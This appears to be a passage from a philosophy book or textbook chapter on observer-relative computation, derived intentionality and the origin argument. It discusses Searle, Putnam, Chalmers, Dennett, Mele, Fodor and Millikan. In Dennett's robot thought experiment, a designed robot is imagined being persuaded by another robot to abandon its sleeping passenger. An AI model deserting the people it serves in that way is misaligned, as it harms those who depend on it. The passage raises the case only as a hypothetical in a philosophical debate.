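*From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) illustrates the idea with one of the simplest computing devices. It has two input wires and one output wire, each carrying either 5 volts (high) or 0 volts (low). The output is high only when both inputs are high. To describe this as logic, we have to decide which voltage stands for 1, or "true", and which for 0, or "false".

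| Inputs | Output | High read as 1: AND | High read as 0: OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

On the first reading, the output is true only when both inputs are true, so the device computes AND. On the second, the output is true when at least one input is true, so it computes OR. The device itself is the same in both cases. The two readings are related by one of De Morgan's laws, which says that "a or b" is true exactly when "not-a and not-b" is false. Bishop and Nasuto take the example from a 2013 paper by Spencer and colleagues and conclude that what any logical system computes depends on the mapping an observer uses.

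### Searle's wall

Turing defined computation in terms of a machine that writes 0s and 1s on a tape. A home computer contains no tape and no actual 0s and 1s, only things we can treat as 0s and 1s. The philosopher Ned Block points out that these could be levels of 4 and 7 volts, or even cats that strain at their leashes to open gates. Cognitive scientists tend to welcome this variety because they think computers are like carburettors, which can be made of brass or steel. Searle replies that something is a carburettor because of its physical effects, whereas something is a computer because we assign 0s and 1s to it. Nobody claims to make carburettors out of pigeons, but Pylyshyn did suggest that trained pigeons could carry out a computation.

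The first of Searle's two conclusions is that everything would be a digital computer. The wall behind him would be running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every other program too, including any program in the brain. He admits that a stricter definition of computation that included causal relations between a program's states could probably block this result.

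Searle's second conclusion, which he considers deeper, is that syntax, unlike mass, is not a physical feature. We might discover natural objects shaped like chairs, but they would function as chairs only if somebody used or regarded them as chairs. Similarly, we might find the same pattern of events in a brain as in a computer running a text editor, but it would be a computation only if somebody interpreted it as one. Searle therefore says that the claim that the brain is a digital computer has no clear sense, rather than that it is false.

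He contrasts computing with pumping. Hearts pump blood whatever anyone thinks, so "pump" is not just a label we assign. To show that computing is more like pumping than like being a chair, his opponents have to say which physical facts make it true that a thing is running one program rather than another, and their account should exclude the wall.

### Putnam's rock

Searle gives no detailed argument that the wall contains the right pattern, but Putnam had offered a proof of something similar two years earlier, in an appendix to *Representation and Reality*. Putnam had done much to popularize the computational view of the mind in the 1960s, but was now attacking it. His theorem, which Giunti (2017) quotes, is that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton".

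A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a table showing which state follows which. Putnam's proof concerns inputless automata, in which nothing from outside affects what comes next. An open system is one that outside influences can reach, such as a rock. The proof goes roughly as follows, in the version given by Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*:

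1. Choose a rock and a period of seven minutes.
2. Light and gravity from outside affect the rock all the time, so its total physical state, described in perfect detail, is never the same twice.
3. Let s₁ be the range of total states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the range for the second, and so on up to s₇.
4. Choose an automaton, such as one that alternates between states A and B. In seven steps it goes through ABABABA.
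5. Map the rock's states onto the automaton's:

s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇ → A

s₂ or s₄ or s₆ → B

Under this mapping, the rock goes through the states ABABABA. We can do the same for any inputless automaton, because the rock is always in a new state and we can label that state as the automaton's next state. If going through the states of the right automaton were enough to have a mind, the rock would have a mind.

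### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objects that the rock matches only one run of the automaton. The automaton's table determines what *would* follow each state, however the machine got into it. Under slightly different conditions, Putnam's rock might have gone from the state labelled A to one with no label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock warming in the morning sun. We could label its rising temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1, but in the evening a rock at the first temperature would cool rather than warm to the second. An automaton may also have states that a particular run never reaches, and Putnam's mapping doesn't cover them.

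So Chalmers requires that for every step from P to Q in the automaton's table, if the physical system *were* in a state that maps onto P, this would cause it to enter a state that maps onto Q. This requirement excludes Putnam's rock as he describes it, but Chalmers shows that it is still too easy to satisfy. A rock would implement every inputless automaton, even on this stricter definition, if it contained a clock (a part that reliably goes through a series of states) and a dial (a part that stays wherever somebody sets it). Chalmers infers that inputless automata are too simple to describe a mind. They are like wind-up toys, which can work in only one way, whereas what a person does next also depends on what happens to her.

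Adding inputs doesn't completely solve the problem. A machine could take in numbers, test at length whether each is prime, and then print 0 whatever the answer. A much simpler machine could just print 0. If the simpler machine also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, there is a mapping on which it implements the automaton that tests for primes.

Chalmers therefore adds that the automaton's states must have parts, as a computer's memory has cells. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the table specifies. A system could still meet these conditions without really running the program if every part recorded the previous state of every other part, but it would have to grow enormously. With only three parts, the record would triple in size at every step, so after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long.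 Chalmers thinks we should exclude such systems even though they are merely possible, perhaps by requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each step, but he admits that he hasn't worked out how.

On this account, Searle's wall is almost certainly not running WordStar. To run it, the wall would need a region of plaster for each part of the program's state, and a change in one region would have to alter the others as the program requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further test proposed by Anderson and Piccinini (2024). We must be able to learn exactly as much about the rest of the computation from each physical state as from the computational state it maps onto. The warm rock fails because we can tell from its temperature, but not from the label 0, whether this is the first 0 or the second.

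These replies also help answer Searle's claim that programs have no causal powers of their own. Suppose someone explains a computer's response to a keystroke by saying that it was running one text editor and not another. Searle compares this to saying that a book opens with a remark about happy families because it is *Anna Karenina*, which refers us to what its author had in mind. But the memory chip that a factory fault fills with a working chess program moves its queen to safety because of how its bits are arranged. If they had formed a different program, it would have made a different move. This explanation doesn't mention an author, since the program has none. The program adds no physical force to the circuit's, but saying which of the possible programs the circuit is running is still informative.

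### Bishop's pixies

In *Dancing with Pixies*, Mark Bishop argues that even a single run of a program raises a problem for the claim that computers can be conscious. He begins with Turing's example of a wheel that clicks through three positions unless somebody applies a brake. If we don't know whether the brake will be applied, the wheel could either move or stay where it is after each click. If we know the brake will stay off, only one sequence of positions is possible, as with clockwork.

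Suppose a robot is conscious because of the program it runs. We switch it on, let it look around, and switch it off. Once we fix what its sensors receive during that time, its computational states form a single sequence, which we can map onto the successive states of a machine that only counts. If the robot has experiences purely because it goes through those computational states, the counting machine has them too, and so does every open physical system. Bishop thinks this is absurd, so he concludes that running a program cannot make anything conscious.

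Douglas Hofstadter objected that we can construct such mappings only after the program has run. Bishop replies that this makes no difference, since reading 5 volts as "true" is also just a mapping. But we can choose that reading once and then use the device to find out things we didn't know. Nobody could use the rock to find out what 17 times 23 is, because we would need the answer to label the rock.

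Chalmers objects that the counting machine wouldn't have responded differently to different inputs. Bishop replies in *Counterfactuals cannot count* with a thought experiment about a robot looking at something red. Suppose we remove, one at a time, the instructions that the robot would have followed if its inputs had been different. Nothing that happens in the robot during the run changes, and it goes on reporting red. If its experience faded or vanished, that would be because we had removed instructions it was never going to use. Bishop regards the view that this could happen as a form of dualism.

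This is a serious argument if experience depends only on what actually happens. But after the deletions, the robot's camera, memory and processor still affect one another, and getting from that robot to a machine that merely counts takes a further step. Chalmers's requirement about separate parts is meant to exclude that step. Bishop could answer that the parts' independence also depends on what would have happened if some of them had been in other states. So the dispute is about whether unexercised capacities can matter to experience, and neither side has settled it.

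How a system would have responded to other inputs clearly matters to understanding. A man who says "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, but would have said "Paris" to any question, does not know the capital of France. Bishop himself allows that understanding a language may require being able to respond to other inputs. Wanting is similar. If the chess program would have left its queen in place under any other attack, it would be odd to say that the program wants to keep the queen. So even if the argument about pixies succeeds against conscious programs, it doesn't show that a rock understands or wants whatever a computer does.

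### Computing as a function

Chalmers grants that computation is relative to observers in a weak sense, because most physical systems implement more than one automaton and we can choose which to mention. On his account everything computes something, since every system implements a trivial automaton with a single state. He also accepts that one computer running two suitable programs might have two minds. Shagrir thinks cases where one system implements several automata at once undermine the claim that the right computation is enough for a mind.

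The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini finds this too generous. In *Does Computation Require Representation?* (2015), he starts from mechanisms, which are systems of organised parts that perform functions, and asks what gives organisms and artefacts their functions. In *Computing Mechanisms*, he defines a computing mechanism as one whose function is to produce strings of output from strings of input by following a general rule that applies to all the relevant strings. Neither a rock nor a stomach is a computing mechanism, since a rock has no such function and a stomach has a different one. It can also be a plain fact that a calculator is computing badly, because it has a function it is failing to perform.

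In *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013), the computer scientist Zenil doubts that Piccinini has good grounds for saying that stomachs don't compute, since they are mechanisms too. He suggests measuring how far one can program a thing to behave differently, which would make computing a matter of degree.

Piccinini's account leaves people a role in determining a machine's function. A calculator presumably has the function of adding because people made it, and use it, to add. That doesn't mean anyone who looks at a calculator can decide what it computes. Similarly, a corkscrew is for opening bottles because of how people use corkscrews, and a visitor who takes one for a sculpture is wrong about what it is.

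### What is left of the AND/OR case

None of these replies shows that the device computes AND rather than OR. Both readings work for every possible input, and both treat the wires as separate parts. Both also fit the function that a defender of Piccinini could give the device, which is to produce a high voltage when both inputs are high. Harbecke and Shagrir argue that what a system computes depends on its wider surroundings, not just on the system and its close environment.

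Suppose the device controls a blade that cuts paper. Each button sends a high voltage while somebody presses it, and the blade falls only if the output is high. We could say that the blade falls if the left hand *and* the right hand are on the buttons, or that it stays up if the left hand *or* the right hand is off. Both describe the same safety rule, and we can still choose which condition to call "true".

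The wiring still rules out many computations. Of the sixteen possible truth tables for two inputs and one output, the device can compute only AND or OR if we use the same code on every wire. If we choose a separate code for each wire, it can compute eight of the sixteen, but never "exactly one input is true". Choosing a code is like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The same room is at 20 degrees on one scale and 68 on the other, but we don't conclude that its warmth depends on the observer.

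The example also seems to be more about semantics than syntax. The rule that the output is high only when both inputs are high mentions no meanings, like the clerk's rule about the letters Q and P. We need a meaning only when we call a high voltage "true". Piccinini separates what a mechanism computes from what its states mean, so he can accept that the device follows one rule however we read it. On this view, the AND/OR case supports Searle's earlier claim that syntax is not enough for semantics, but not his later claim that syntax depends on an observer.

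Searle would say that even "high" is our label, because real voltages vary and somebody has to count 4.9 volts and 5.1 volts as the same. But the device responds to both in the same way whether or not anybody counts them as the same. Bishop and Nasuto argue that the states of a single mechanism can be divided up in several incompatible ways. The two descriptions of the blade, at least, are compatible, and although we choose which one to use, we don't make either of them true.

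### Chess pieces and coloured lights

Bishop and Nasuto argue, against the mechanistic account, that computation depends on observers. They build on a recent paper by Alexander Lerchner, which describes an "abstraction fallacy" of mistaking computational descriptions for physical processes. They find an earlier version of the idea in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), in which Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores argue that computers are tools that express the intentions and commitments of their designers and users, and that a computation gets its meaning from the practices in which people use it. This is close to the claim that machines extend their designers' will.

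Winograd and Flores give the example of a "display hack". Programmers treated the contents of some storage cells, which had nothing to do with pictures, as coordinates on a screen, and unexpectedly regular patterns appeared. One such program could aptly be described as drawing a circle, although the idea of a circle had played no part in its design. Winograd and Flores say that this description is given "by some observer after the fact, rather than by its designer". In Bishop's example, an artist uses a chess program to control a strip of coloured lights, with each lamp's colour depending on the piece on one square. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that there is no fact about what the program is doing apart from human practices.

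The lights show that nothing in the program makes its symbols stand for chess pieces. But an engineer could examine the installation to find out whether it is running the same program as the chess computer next door, and her answer could be wrong. People's practices determine whether the installation is playing chess or decorating a gallery, but its next state would depend on its present one in the same way in either case.

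Bishop and Nasuto make a general argument against the mechanistic account. If two different machines can perform the same computation, they argue, then the computation is an abstract type, and it takes a "mapmaker" to say which physical things belong to it. But "pump" is also an abstract type, which includes both hearts and bicycle pumps, and hearts were pumping blood before anyone formed the concept of a pump.

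In *Against computational perspectivalism*, Coelho Mollo discusses philosophers who hold a more moderate view, that what a system computes depends on the perspective from which we explain it. Among them, Dewhurst combines this view with a version of the mechanistic account that doesn't appeal to purposes, while Schweizer rejects the mechanistic account entirely. Bishop and Nasuto have a stronger case when they say that an accurate computational description doesn't show that a machine's states matter to the machine. A system could satisfy Chalmers's or Piccinini's account of computation without caring about anything.

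Even if Winograd and Flores are right about computation, the designer's intentions don't settle what a machine is doing. Whoever wrote the display hack didn't intend to draw a circle, and whoever wrote the chess program didn't intend to light a gallery. If the lighting of the gallery expresses anyone's will, it is the artist's.

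## Does having a designer prevent a thing from having purposes of its own?

The artist who used a chess program to light a gallery gave its states a new use without changing the program. Premise 2 of the origin argument says that when a designer causes a thing to have goals and meanings, these are derived from the designer's own. We can test this premise by comparing things that are exactly alike but have different histories. If having a designer prevents a thing from having purposes of its own, a difference in history should be enough to remove those purposes.

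### A coin-tester goes to Panama

In 1987, Dennett gave the example of the coin tester in an American drinks machine. A quarter puts the device into a state, Q, in which it accepts the coin. We might say that Q means "this is a US quarter", and that the device makes a mistake when certain worthless metal discs also put it into Q. But the device responds only to properties such as weight and diameter, so we could just as well describe it as a faultless detector of quarters or such discs. Dennett says it is a quarter-detector only because its designers, builders, owners and users intend it to detect quarters.

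Now somebody ships the device to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and vending machines can't tell the two coins apart. In Panama the device accepts quarter-balboas, and accepting a US quarter now counts as the mistake. Q's meaning has changed, although nothing inside the device is different.

Dennett asks when the change happens. Giving the device a memory, such as a counter that keeps its total from the United States, doesn't seem to settle the question. He thinks the answer depends on how the device got to Panama. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, then it is correct the first time it accepts one. If it arrived by accident, the first acceptance means nothing, and Q gets its new meaning only when somebody sees that the device is useful and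 puts it to work.

This seems right about coin-testers, but it doesn't much help the origin argument. The American designer has not changed her mind and may never hear of the move. If Q got its meaning from her purposes, it would still mean "this is a US quarter". Q gets its meaning from whoever is using the device, and the designer matters only as long as people use it as she intended.

### A robot for a sleeping passenger

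Dennett's second case is a machine that nobody is using in this way. A woman wants to see the 25th century, and the only way to live that long is to lie unconscious in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for more than four hundred years. She could put it in a fixed installation, but somebody might decide to build a road there. So she puts the capsule inside a giant robot that can move away from danger and find new sources of energy, and she designs the robot to protect her above all else.

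The designer can't steer her robot while she is unconscious, so it has to make its own plans. It may have to compete with other people's robots for fuel and water, or form alliances with them. It sets subsidiary goals based on its current situation, and these may lead to century-long projects she would have thought foolish. Another robot may even persuade it to give up protecting her and serve some other cause.

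Samuel would call the robot's plans subsidiary intentions, derived from hers by rules she specified. That reasonably describes a detour to find fuel, but it fits the robot's desertion much less well, because her wish to survive is not a wish for anything the robot is now doing. Dennett thinks people who say artefacts have only derived intentionality must still insist that this robot never really plans or decides anything.

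### Did our genes design us?

He then applies the same reasoning to human beings, using the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as "survival machines" for their genes.

1. The robot has only derived intentionality, because a design process built it to serve someone else's interests.
2. Natural selection is a design process, and it built human beings to preserve their genes.
3. So human beings have only derived intentionality too.

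The parallel extends to disobedience, since a couple who decide not to have children do nothing to pass on their genes, much as the robot may end up doing nothing for its passenger.

Dennett grants that a computer's intentionality is derived and says the same of ours. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, points out that this is a surprising way to defend thinking machines, since their defenders usually deny that a computer's intentionality is derived. Dennett says a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper. If anything has original intentionality, it is natural selection, but only in the sense that its "purposes" come from nowhere else; nothing in the process represents them.

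Dennett adds that there is sometimes no fact about what those purposes are. The panda's "thumb" is a wrist bone that evolution has adapted to a new use. Treating it as a thumb will rarely lead us wrong, but Dennett denies that it has a real function beyond what the best interpretation gives it. He says the same about thoughts. Suppose Jones unknowingly travels to a planet where the animals that look like horses are another species, called schmorses. He sees one through a window. Does he mistakenly think he sees a horse, or correctly think he sees a schmorse? Fodor and Searle would expect this question to have an answer, whether or not anyone could discover it. Dennett thinks there may be none, as with the coin-tester.

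These are different claims, and the second doesn't support the first. Even if nothing settles whether Jones's thought is about horses or schmorses, the thought doesn't belong to anyone else. The franchise holder gave the coin-tester's state a new meaning by using it, whereas only Jones has used Jones's thought.

### Purposes that nobody had

Critics of step 2 say that natural selection has no purposes to pass on. Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, contrasts it with his Granny, who breeds zinnias for market. The zinnias that fetch the best prices also happen to have elaborate roots, so she can't select for one without getting the other. She still selects them for their price, because that is what she has in mind. Natural selection has no mind, so it can't favor one trait over the other in this way. If all the little black dots in a pond are flies, frogs that aim at flies and frogs that aim at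 black dots will eat equally well, and there is no breeder to prefer one kind of frog. Fodor thinks that people who appeal to Mother Nature here are appealing to a fiction, which has no causal powers.

Searle makes a similar objection. He says Darwin's great contribution was to remove purpose from evolution, so it is a mistake to look to evolution for the source of our own purposes. In *Theory of Mind and Darwin's Legacy*, Searle (2014) says that consciousness creates whatever is observer-relative but is not observer-relative itself. On this view, genes can't be the ultimate source of borrowed meaning because they aren't conscious.

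Dennett has answered both the neglect of his argument and Fodor's objection. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) says he was astonished that philosophers dismissed the idea of survival machines as too radical, since the biology behind it is not controversial. But the critics can accept the biology. They reject the description of genes as having interests that our thoughts serve as a robot serves its passenger. In *Granny versus mother nature* (1996), Dennett says that Fodor has missed the chief beauty of Darwin's theory, which explains how meaning can come "by incremental steps, out of the meaningless".

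Meaning may well have arisen this way. But if it did, our intentionality is original, because meaning that grew out of something meaningless was not derived from any earlier meaning. Dennett's answer to Fodor therefore implies that human beings have the original intentionality that his robot story was supposed to show they lack.

Some philosophers avoid this problem by denying that purposes exist. Rosenberg (2012), in *How Jerry Fodor slid down the slippery slope to Anti-Darwinism*, holds that natural selection produces only the appearance of purpose and that there are no purposes in nature. If "nature" includes human brains, then people and machines are alike again, since neither have purposes. Someone who believes this cannot use the origin argument, because the designers would have no purposes to give their machines.

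### A white shirt

Nanay has a different objection to Dennett. He points out that a thing is not derived just because something outside it helps explain it. His shirt is white partly because he managed not to drip coffee on it that morning, but nobody would say its colour is derived from his care. So even if natural selection helps explain why we have thoughts, our thoughts need not be derived from it.

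Some philosophers of biology doubt that selection even explains why an individual has a particular trait. Suppose a mother passes on a useful trait to her daughter, and the daughter's uncle, who lacks the trait, dies young. The daughter has the trait because a mutation produced it and she inherited it, and her uncle's death played no part. Nanay notes that this argument is disputed, and that it may still allow selection to explain why a trait is common in a population.

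Nanay thinks that if a programmer designed a computer to do a certain calculation, that is enough to explain why doing it is the computer's function. A heart is different, because evolution selected the hearts of its owner's ancestors, not this heart. To explain this heart's function, we have to say what makes it the same kind of thing as those hearts. If we answer that they share a function, we are assuming what we wanted to explain. We can't appeal to shape, since a malformed heart is still a heart. Common descent doesn't work either, because an eagle's wing and the foreleg of an ancient amphibian are related by descent but are different kinds of limb. Nanay concludes that a computer's intentionality is derived in a sense in which ours is not, though he adds that this does not show that computers can't think.

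The coin-tester is a problem for the first half of this contrast. Its designer built it to detect US quarters, but in Panama that is no longer its function, so the designer's intention doesn't settle what even a simple artefact is for. Nanay's shirt also helps a defender of machines. If having an external explanation doesn't make our thoughts derived, then having a programmer as the explanation doesn't, on its own, make a machine's states derived either.

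### A human being built to a plan

A third answer to Dennett's argument is to reject step 1. Even if the robot has no intentionality of its own, the reason isn't that somebody designed it. The textbook section *Artefacts* supports this answer with a thought experiment in which chemists learn to synthesise people out of ordinary human tissue. Such people would presumably have pains, desires and purposes as we do, because they would share our physiology. So being an artefact doesn't rule out having purposes of one's own.

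Suppose a laboratory assembles a woman, cell by cell, to run a remote lighthouse, and arranges her brain so that she likes solitude. Another woman, exactly like her, was born in the usual way. It would be very strange to say that the second woman wants to be alone while the first only carries out the laboratory's wish. The laboratory's director wanted a lighthouse keeper, and he may hate being alone himself. If he closes the lighthouse, she will still like solitude, even though that is no longer useful to him.

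*Artefacts* doesn't conclude that a computer would have goals of this kind if it could pass for a person in conversation. A medical expert system may ask about a patient's fever and, when asked why, explain that it is testing a hypothesis. If we keep asking why, the explanations end at the goal of producing the answer the user requested. A doctor may also want to relieve suffering, or be fascinated by the disease. On this view, the program's goals all concern its output, and nothing would satisfy or disappoint it. That is a plausible reason to deny that the program wants anything, but it would be just as good a reason if the program had come into existence by accident.

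Some philosophers think that whether a being has thoughts can depend on its history. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines Athena, who comes into existence by magic as an adult with a full set of beliefs and values. Mele (2025) notes in *Moral Responsibility* that Davidson's theory of meaning implies that she has no thoughts when she first appears, because her states have no history connecting them with the things they seem to be about. Mele contrasts her with "minutelings". Technicians grow cloned human bodies that have never been awake, then give each one a psychological profile copied from a real person, including false memories. The minuteling wakes up and lives for at most a minute. Mele says that even if Davidson is right about Athena, a minuteling can have beliefs and desires because of how it got them.

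If this is right, the minuteling has thoughts *because* they came from somebody else, and Athena has none because nobody passed any on to her. The origin argument requires history to matter in the opposite way.

### Diana and Ernie

A designer who planned a person's every act may still seem to leave that person with no will of his own. Mele's zygote argument is about such a designer. The goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, which means that the past and the laws of nature allow only one possible future, and she knows enough about both to work it out. She creates a zygote, or fertilised egg, in a woman called Mary, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, whose action in thirty years will bring about the event. Nobody interferes with Ernie after she creates the zygote. He thinks the matter over, judges that the action is the best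 thing to do, and does it.

De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, give the general form of such arguments. Applied to Ernie it goes like this:

1. Ernie does not act freely and is not responsible for what he does.
2. There is no difference between Ernie and an ordinary person in a deterministic universe that matters to freedom or responsibility.
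3. So ordinary people in a deterministic universe are not free or responsible either.

Incompatibilists, who think that determinism rules out free will, can accept this argument as it stands. *Manipulation and Moral Standing* describes their verdict that once we learn someone else settled the details of a person's life, we should no longer judge him responsible for what he does. Todd, in *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, defends a related conclusion by asking why Diana isn't nervous. If she had given Ernie the freedom to do otherwise, she should worry that he might do otherwise.

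Compatibilists think people can be free in a deterministic universe, so they must reject one of the premises. Many reject the first. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, the philosopher John Martin Fischer replaces Diana with an ordinary couple, John and Mary, and argues that their intentions in conceiving Ernie are irrelevant to whether he is responsible for something he does thirty years later. Harry Frankfurt goes further and says that if a man does what he wants to do and is wholeheartedly behind it, then as far as his responsibility is concerned, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Others reject the second premise. They accept that Ernie isn't responsible but say that Diana's plan makes him different from the rest of us. Schlosser also rejects the second premise in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*.

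Both sides appeal to intuitions about Ernie, so the intuitions of people with no theory to defend also matter. In *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, Cova reports that ordinary people's judgements about such cases do not support the argument.

This dispute is about freedom and responsibility, and everyone in it assumes that Ernie has beliefs and intentions. Diana's plan depends on his having them. Suppose she wants a certain barn to burn, and Ernie lights a smoky fire to drive away some wasps, with no intention of burning the barn. Diana may not care about wasps at all. She caused, foresaw and used his intention to drive them away, but the intention is his and she doesn't share it, so premise 2 of the origin argument is false of him.

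Someone might reply that an intention isn't fully a person's own if another person settled it before he was born. Ernie would then have purposes but lack a will in some more demanding sense. Mickelson suggests in *The Zygote Argument is invalid* (2015) that Ernie may lack free will because he did not create himself, not because his universe is deterministic. But nobody else has created himself either, so if a will requires this, people don't have one, and the origin argument could no longer contrast machines with their designers.

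### Values that arrive overnight

Designers can also change a person who already exists. In another of Mele's stories, Sally is one of the kindest people on earth. While she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and replace them with those of Chuck, who worked for years to become a wholehearted killer. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but she finds that it fits all her other values, and she kills him that afternoon. Many people judge Chuck responsible for his murders but not Sally for hers.

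Sally's values were copied from Chuck, and the psychologists may have been horrified by them. A defender of the origin argument might say that Sally is excused because the values she acted on were really the psychologists', but that wouldn't be quite accurate. De Marco and Cyr also describe Natalie, who is as kind as Sally was until a freak electromagnetic storm changes her brain in the same way. If Natalie isn't responsible for killing her neighbour, it can't be because she acted on somebody else's purposes, because a storm has no purposes.

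Mele's own explanation is that Sally had worked to acquire values that ruled out even the desire to kill, and the psychologists removed them without her consent. He concludes that someone is responsible for an act only if certain things have not happened to her. He doesn't claim that she must already have a past as an agent. This makes Sally's case harder to use against newly built machines. A robot that has just left the factory may not value anything, but nobody has overwritten any earlier values.

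The philosopher Derk Pereboom uses a series of four cases to argue against compatibilism. In the first, neuroscientists can control Professor Plum's brain remotely. Just before he thinks about what to do, they press a button that makes his reasoning so selfish that he decides to kill someone called White. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, he grew up in a selfish society, and in the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic universe. Pereboom says that Plum is not responsible in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next is relevant, so he isn't responsible in the fourth. The philosopher Michael McKenna takes the cases in reverse order. He argues that an open-minded person should start out undecided about the ordinary man, and should therefore end up undecided about Plum in the first case.

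Plum decides to kill White in every case in the series. Even in the first, the neuroscientists do not move his arm, so they need him to reason his way to a decision. They might be running an experiment and have nothing against White. It would be natural to say that they bear most of the blame and that Plum is the one who wants White dead.

### Who is reading the robot?

Plum's neuroscientists did not make him but can keep intervening, whereas Diana made Ernie's zygote and never intervenes again. The coin-tester's owner in Panama didn't build the device and may never open it up, but its state means "quarter-balboa" only because of what he and his customers use it for. If they all lost interest, there would be no further question about which coins it was getting wrong, but Ernie would still want to get rid of the wasps even if Diana lost interest in him.

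So the origin argument is correct about things like the coin-tester, whose states mean something only to the people who use them. The mistake is to infer that a thing is like this from the fact that somebody made it or can still control it.

Dennett's robot is harder to classify. In the year 2200 its designer is unconscious and cannot control it, and nobody is reading its internal states. One of those states goes with a shortage of fuel. Searle could say that if this state means anything, it does so as an unread letter does, because of what somebody once meant by it. But the robot goes looking for fuel, which a letter about a fuel shortage cannot do. Perhaps that is not enough to make the state mean anything to the robot, but then it would not be enough for an identical robot that nobody had designed either.

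## What would make a meaning belong to the system that carries it?

A state inside Dennett's robot makes it look for fuel. Whether that state means anything to the robot depends on what makes any state, in a brain or a machine, about something. Jerry Fodor appeals to laws that connect the state with things in the world, Ruth Garrett Millikan and Fred Dretske to the state's history, and Searle and some other philosophers to consciousness.

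All of these accounts have to explain how a state can be wrong. A belief that there is a fire can be false and still be about fire, whereas mist that we mistake for smoke isn't a sign of fire at all. Millikan (1991), in *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics*, calls explaining such errors a central problem for accounts like hers. A state that isn't a true representation may be a false one, or it may not be a representation at all, and a theory that describes only how thinkers relate to the world when they are right cannot distinguish these cases.

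### Horses on a dark night

On the simplest causal theory, a mental symbol means whatever reliably causes it. Suppose H is the symbol that occurs in a farmer's mind when she sees a horse. On a dark night, a cow at the far end of the field also causes H. We want to say that she has mistaken a cow for a horse. But cows on dark nights reliably cause H, so on the simple theory H means "horse or cow on a dark night", and she has made no mistake. Uslu, in *Fodor's Asymmetric Dependency Theory*, uses a similar horse and cow example to explain what Fodor called the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* has a cruder example. If a blow to the head can make someone think of a dog, a defender of the simple theory has to explain why the thought doesn't mean "dog or blow to the head".

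Fodor published his first solution in *Psychosemantics* (1987). Roughly, H means "horse" if these conditions hold:

1. Horses cause H.
2. Other things, such as cows on dark nights, sometimes cause H as well.
3. If horses did not cause H, the other things would not cause it either.
4. If the other things did not cause H, horses still would.

Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence. When a cow causes H, the farmer is mistaken, because cows can cause H only as long as horses do. Lancaster University's *Fodor*, a set of course notes, connects this with Fodor's idea of robustness, the fact that a thought can mean "cow" even though many things besides cows cause it. The conditions concern only what causes what now and what would cause what if things were different, and include neither an interpreter nor the past.

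Critics doubt that condition 3 holds as often as Fodor needs. In *Covariance II*, Robert Cummins raises the case of shrews that people mistake for mice. One way to put the problem is that shrews and mice both make me think "mouse" because of how they look. If mice came to look like hedgehogs, they would stop making me think "mouse", but shrews would still do so. Fodor could reply that I would withdraw the thought after a closer look at the shrew. But I would withdraw it because I mean to think "mouse" only of mice, so the dependence seems to hold because the thought already has its meaning. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that Fodor has to show that the laws governing actual thinkers depend on one another in this way, not just describe hypothetical cases that meet his conditions.

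### What a signal is for

Millikan starts from what things are for. Her definition of a proper function, defended by Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, looks to history. Roughly, a thing has the function of doing F if one of the following is true:

- It is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists partly because they did.
- It is the product of a device that has the function of doing F, and that normally does F by producing such things.

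A malformed heart that has never pumped blood still has the function of pumping, because it descends from hearts that pumped. Millikan argues that theories without a historical element can't properly account for things that are unable to perform their functions.

She calls a function of the second kind "derived", which is different from derived intentionality. A chameleon may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has been before. The new shade's function is to hide the animal on this particular branch, because the function of the mechanism that produced it is to match the background. The shade's function derives from the mechanism in the chameleon, not from anyone who interprets it.

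To get from functions to meaning, Millikan looks at whatever uses a signal, which she calls its consumer. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Diving has helped beavers survive only when there was danger, so the slap means danger. DeLancey, in *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, explains that a signal's content, on this view, depends on how the animal uses it rather than on how it arises. Notes from the University of Houston add that, for Millikan, a deer's state of alarm means danger even if it is nearly always mistaken, because the state is for protecting the deer from danger. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, treats monkeys' alarm calls in the same way. A call is true if the circumstances make the listening monkey's response the right one for its survival.

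This also gives Millikan an answer to Fodor's complaint that natural selection can't distinguish frogs that aim at flies from frogs that aim at black dots. The frog's stomach, the last consumer in the chain, benefits from a black dot only if it is food, so a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake. It is harder to say whether the frog's state means "fly", "food" or "fly-shaped food". Frances Egan, commenting on Gualtiero Piccinini's blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, says that neither informational nor teleological theories yield content as precise as we normally take thoughts to have. Whatever connects a thought with cows also connects it with undetached parts of cows. This is a problem for Dretske as much as for Millikan. But the state may still be the frog's even if it is unclear whether it is about flies or food.

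### A recipe for thought

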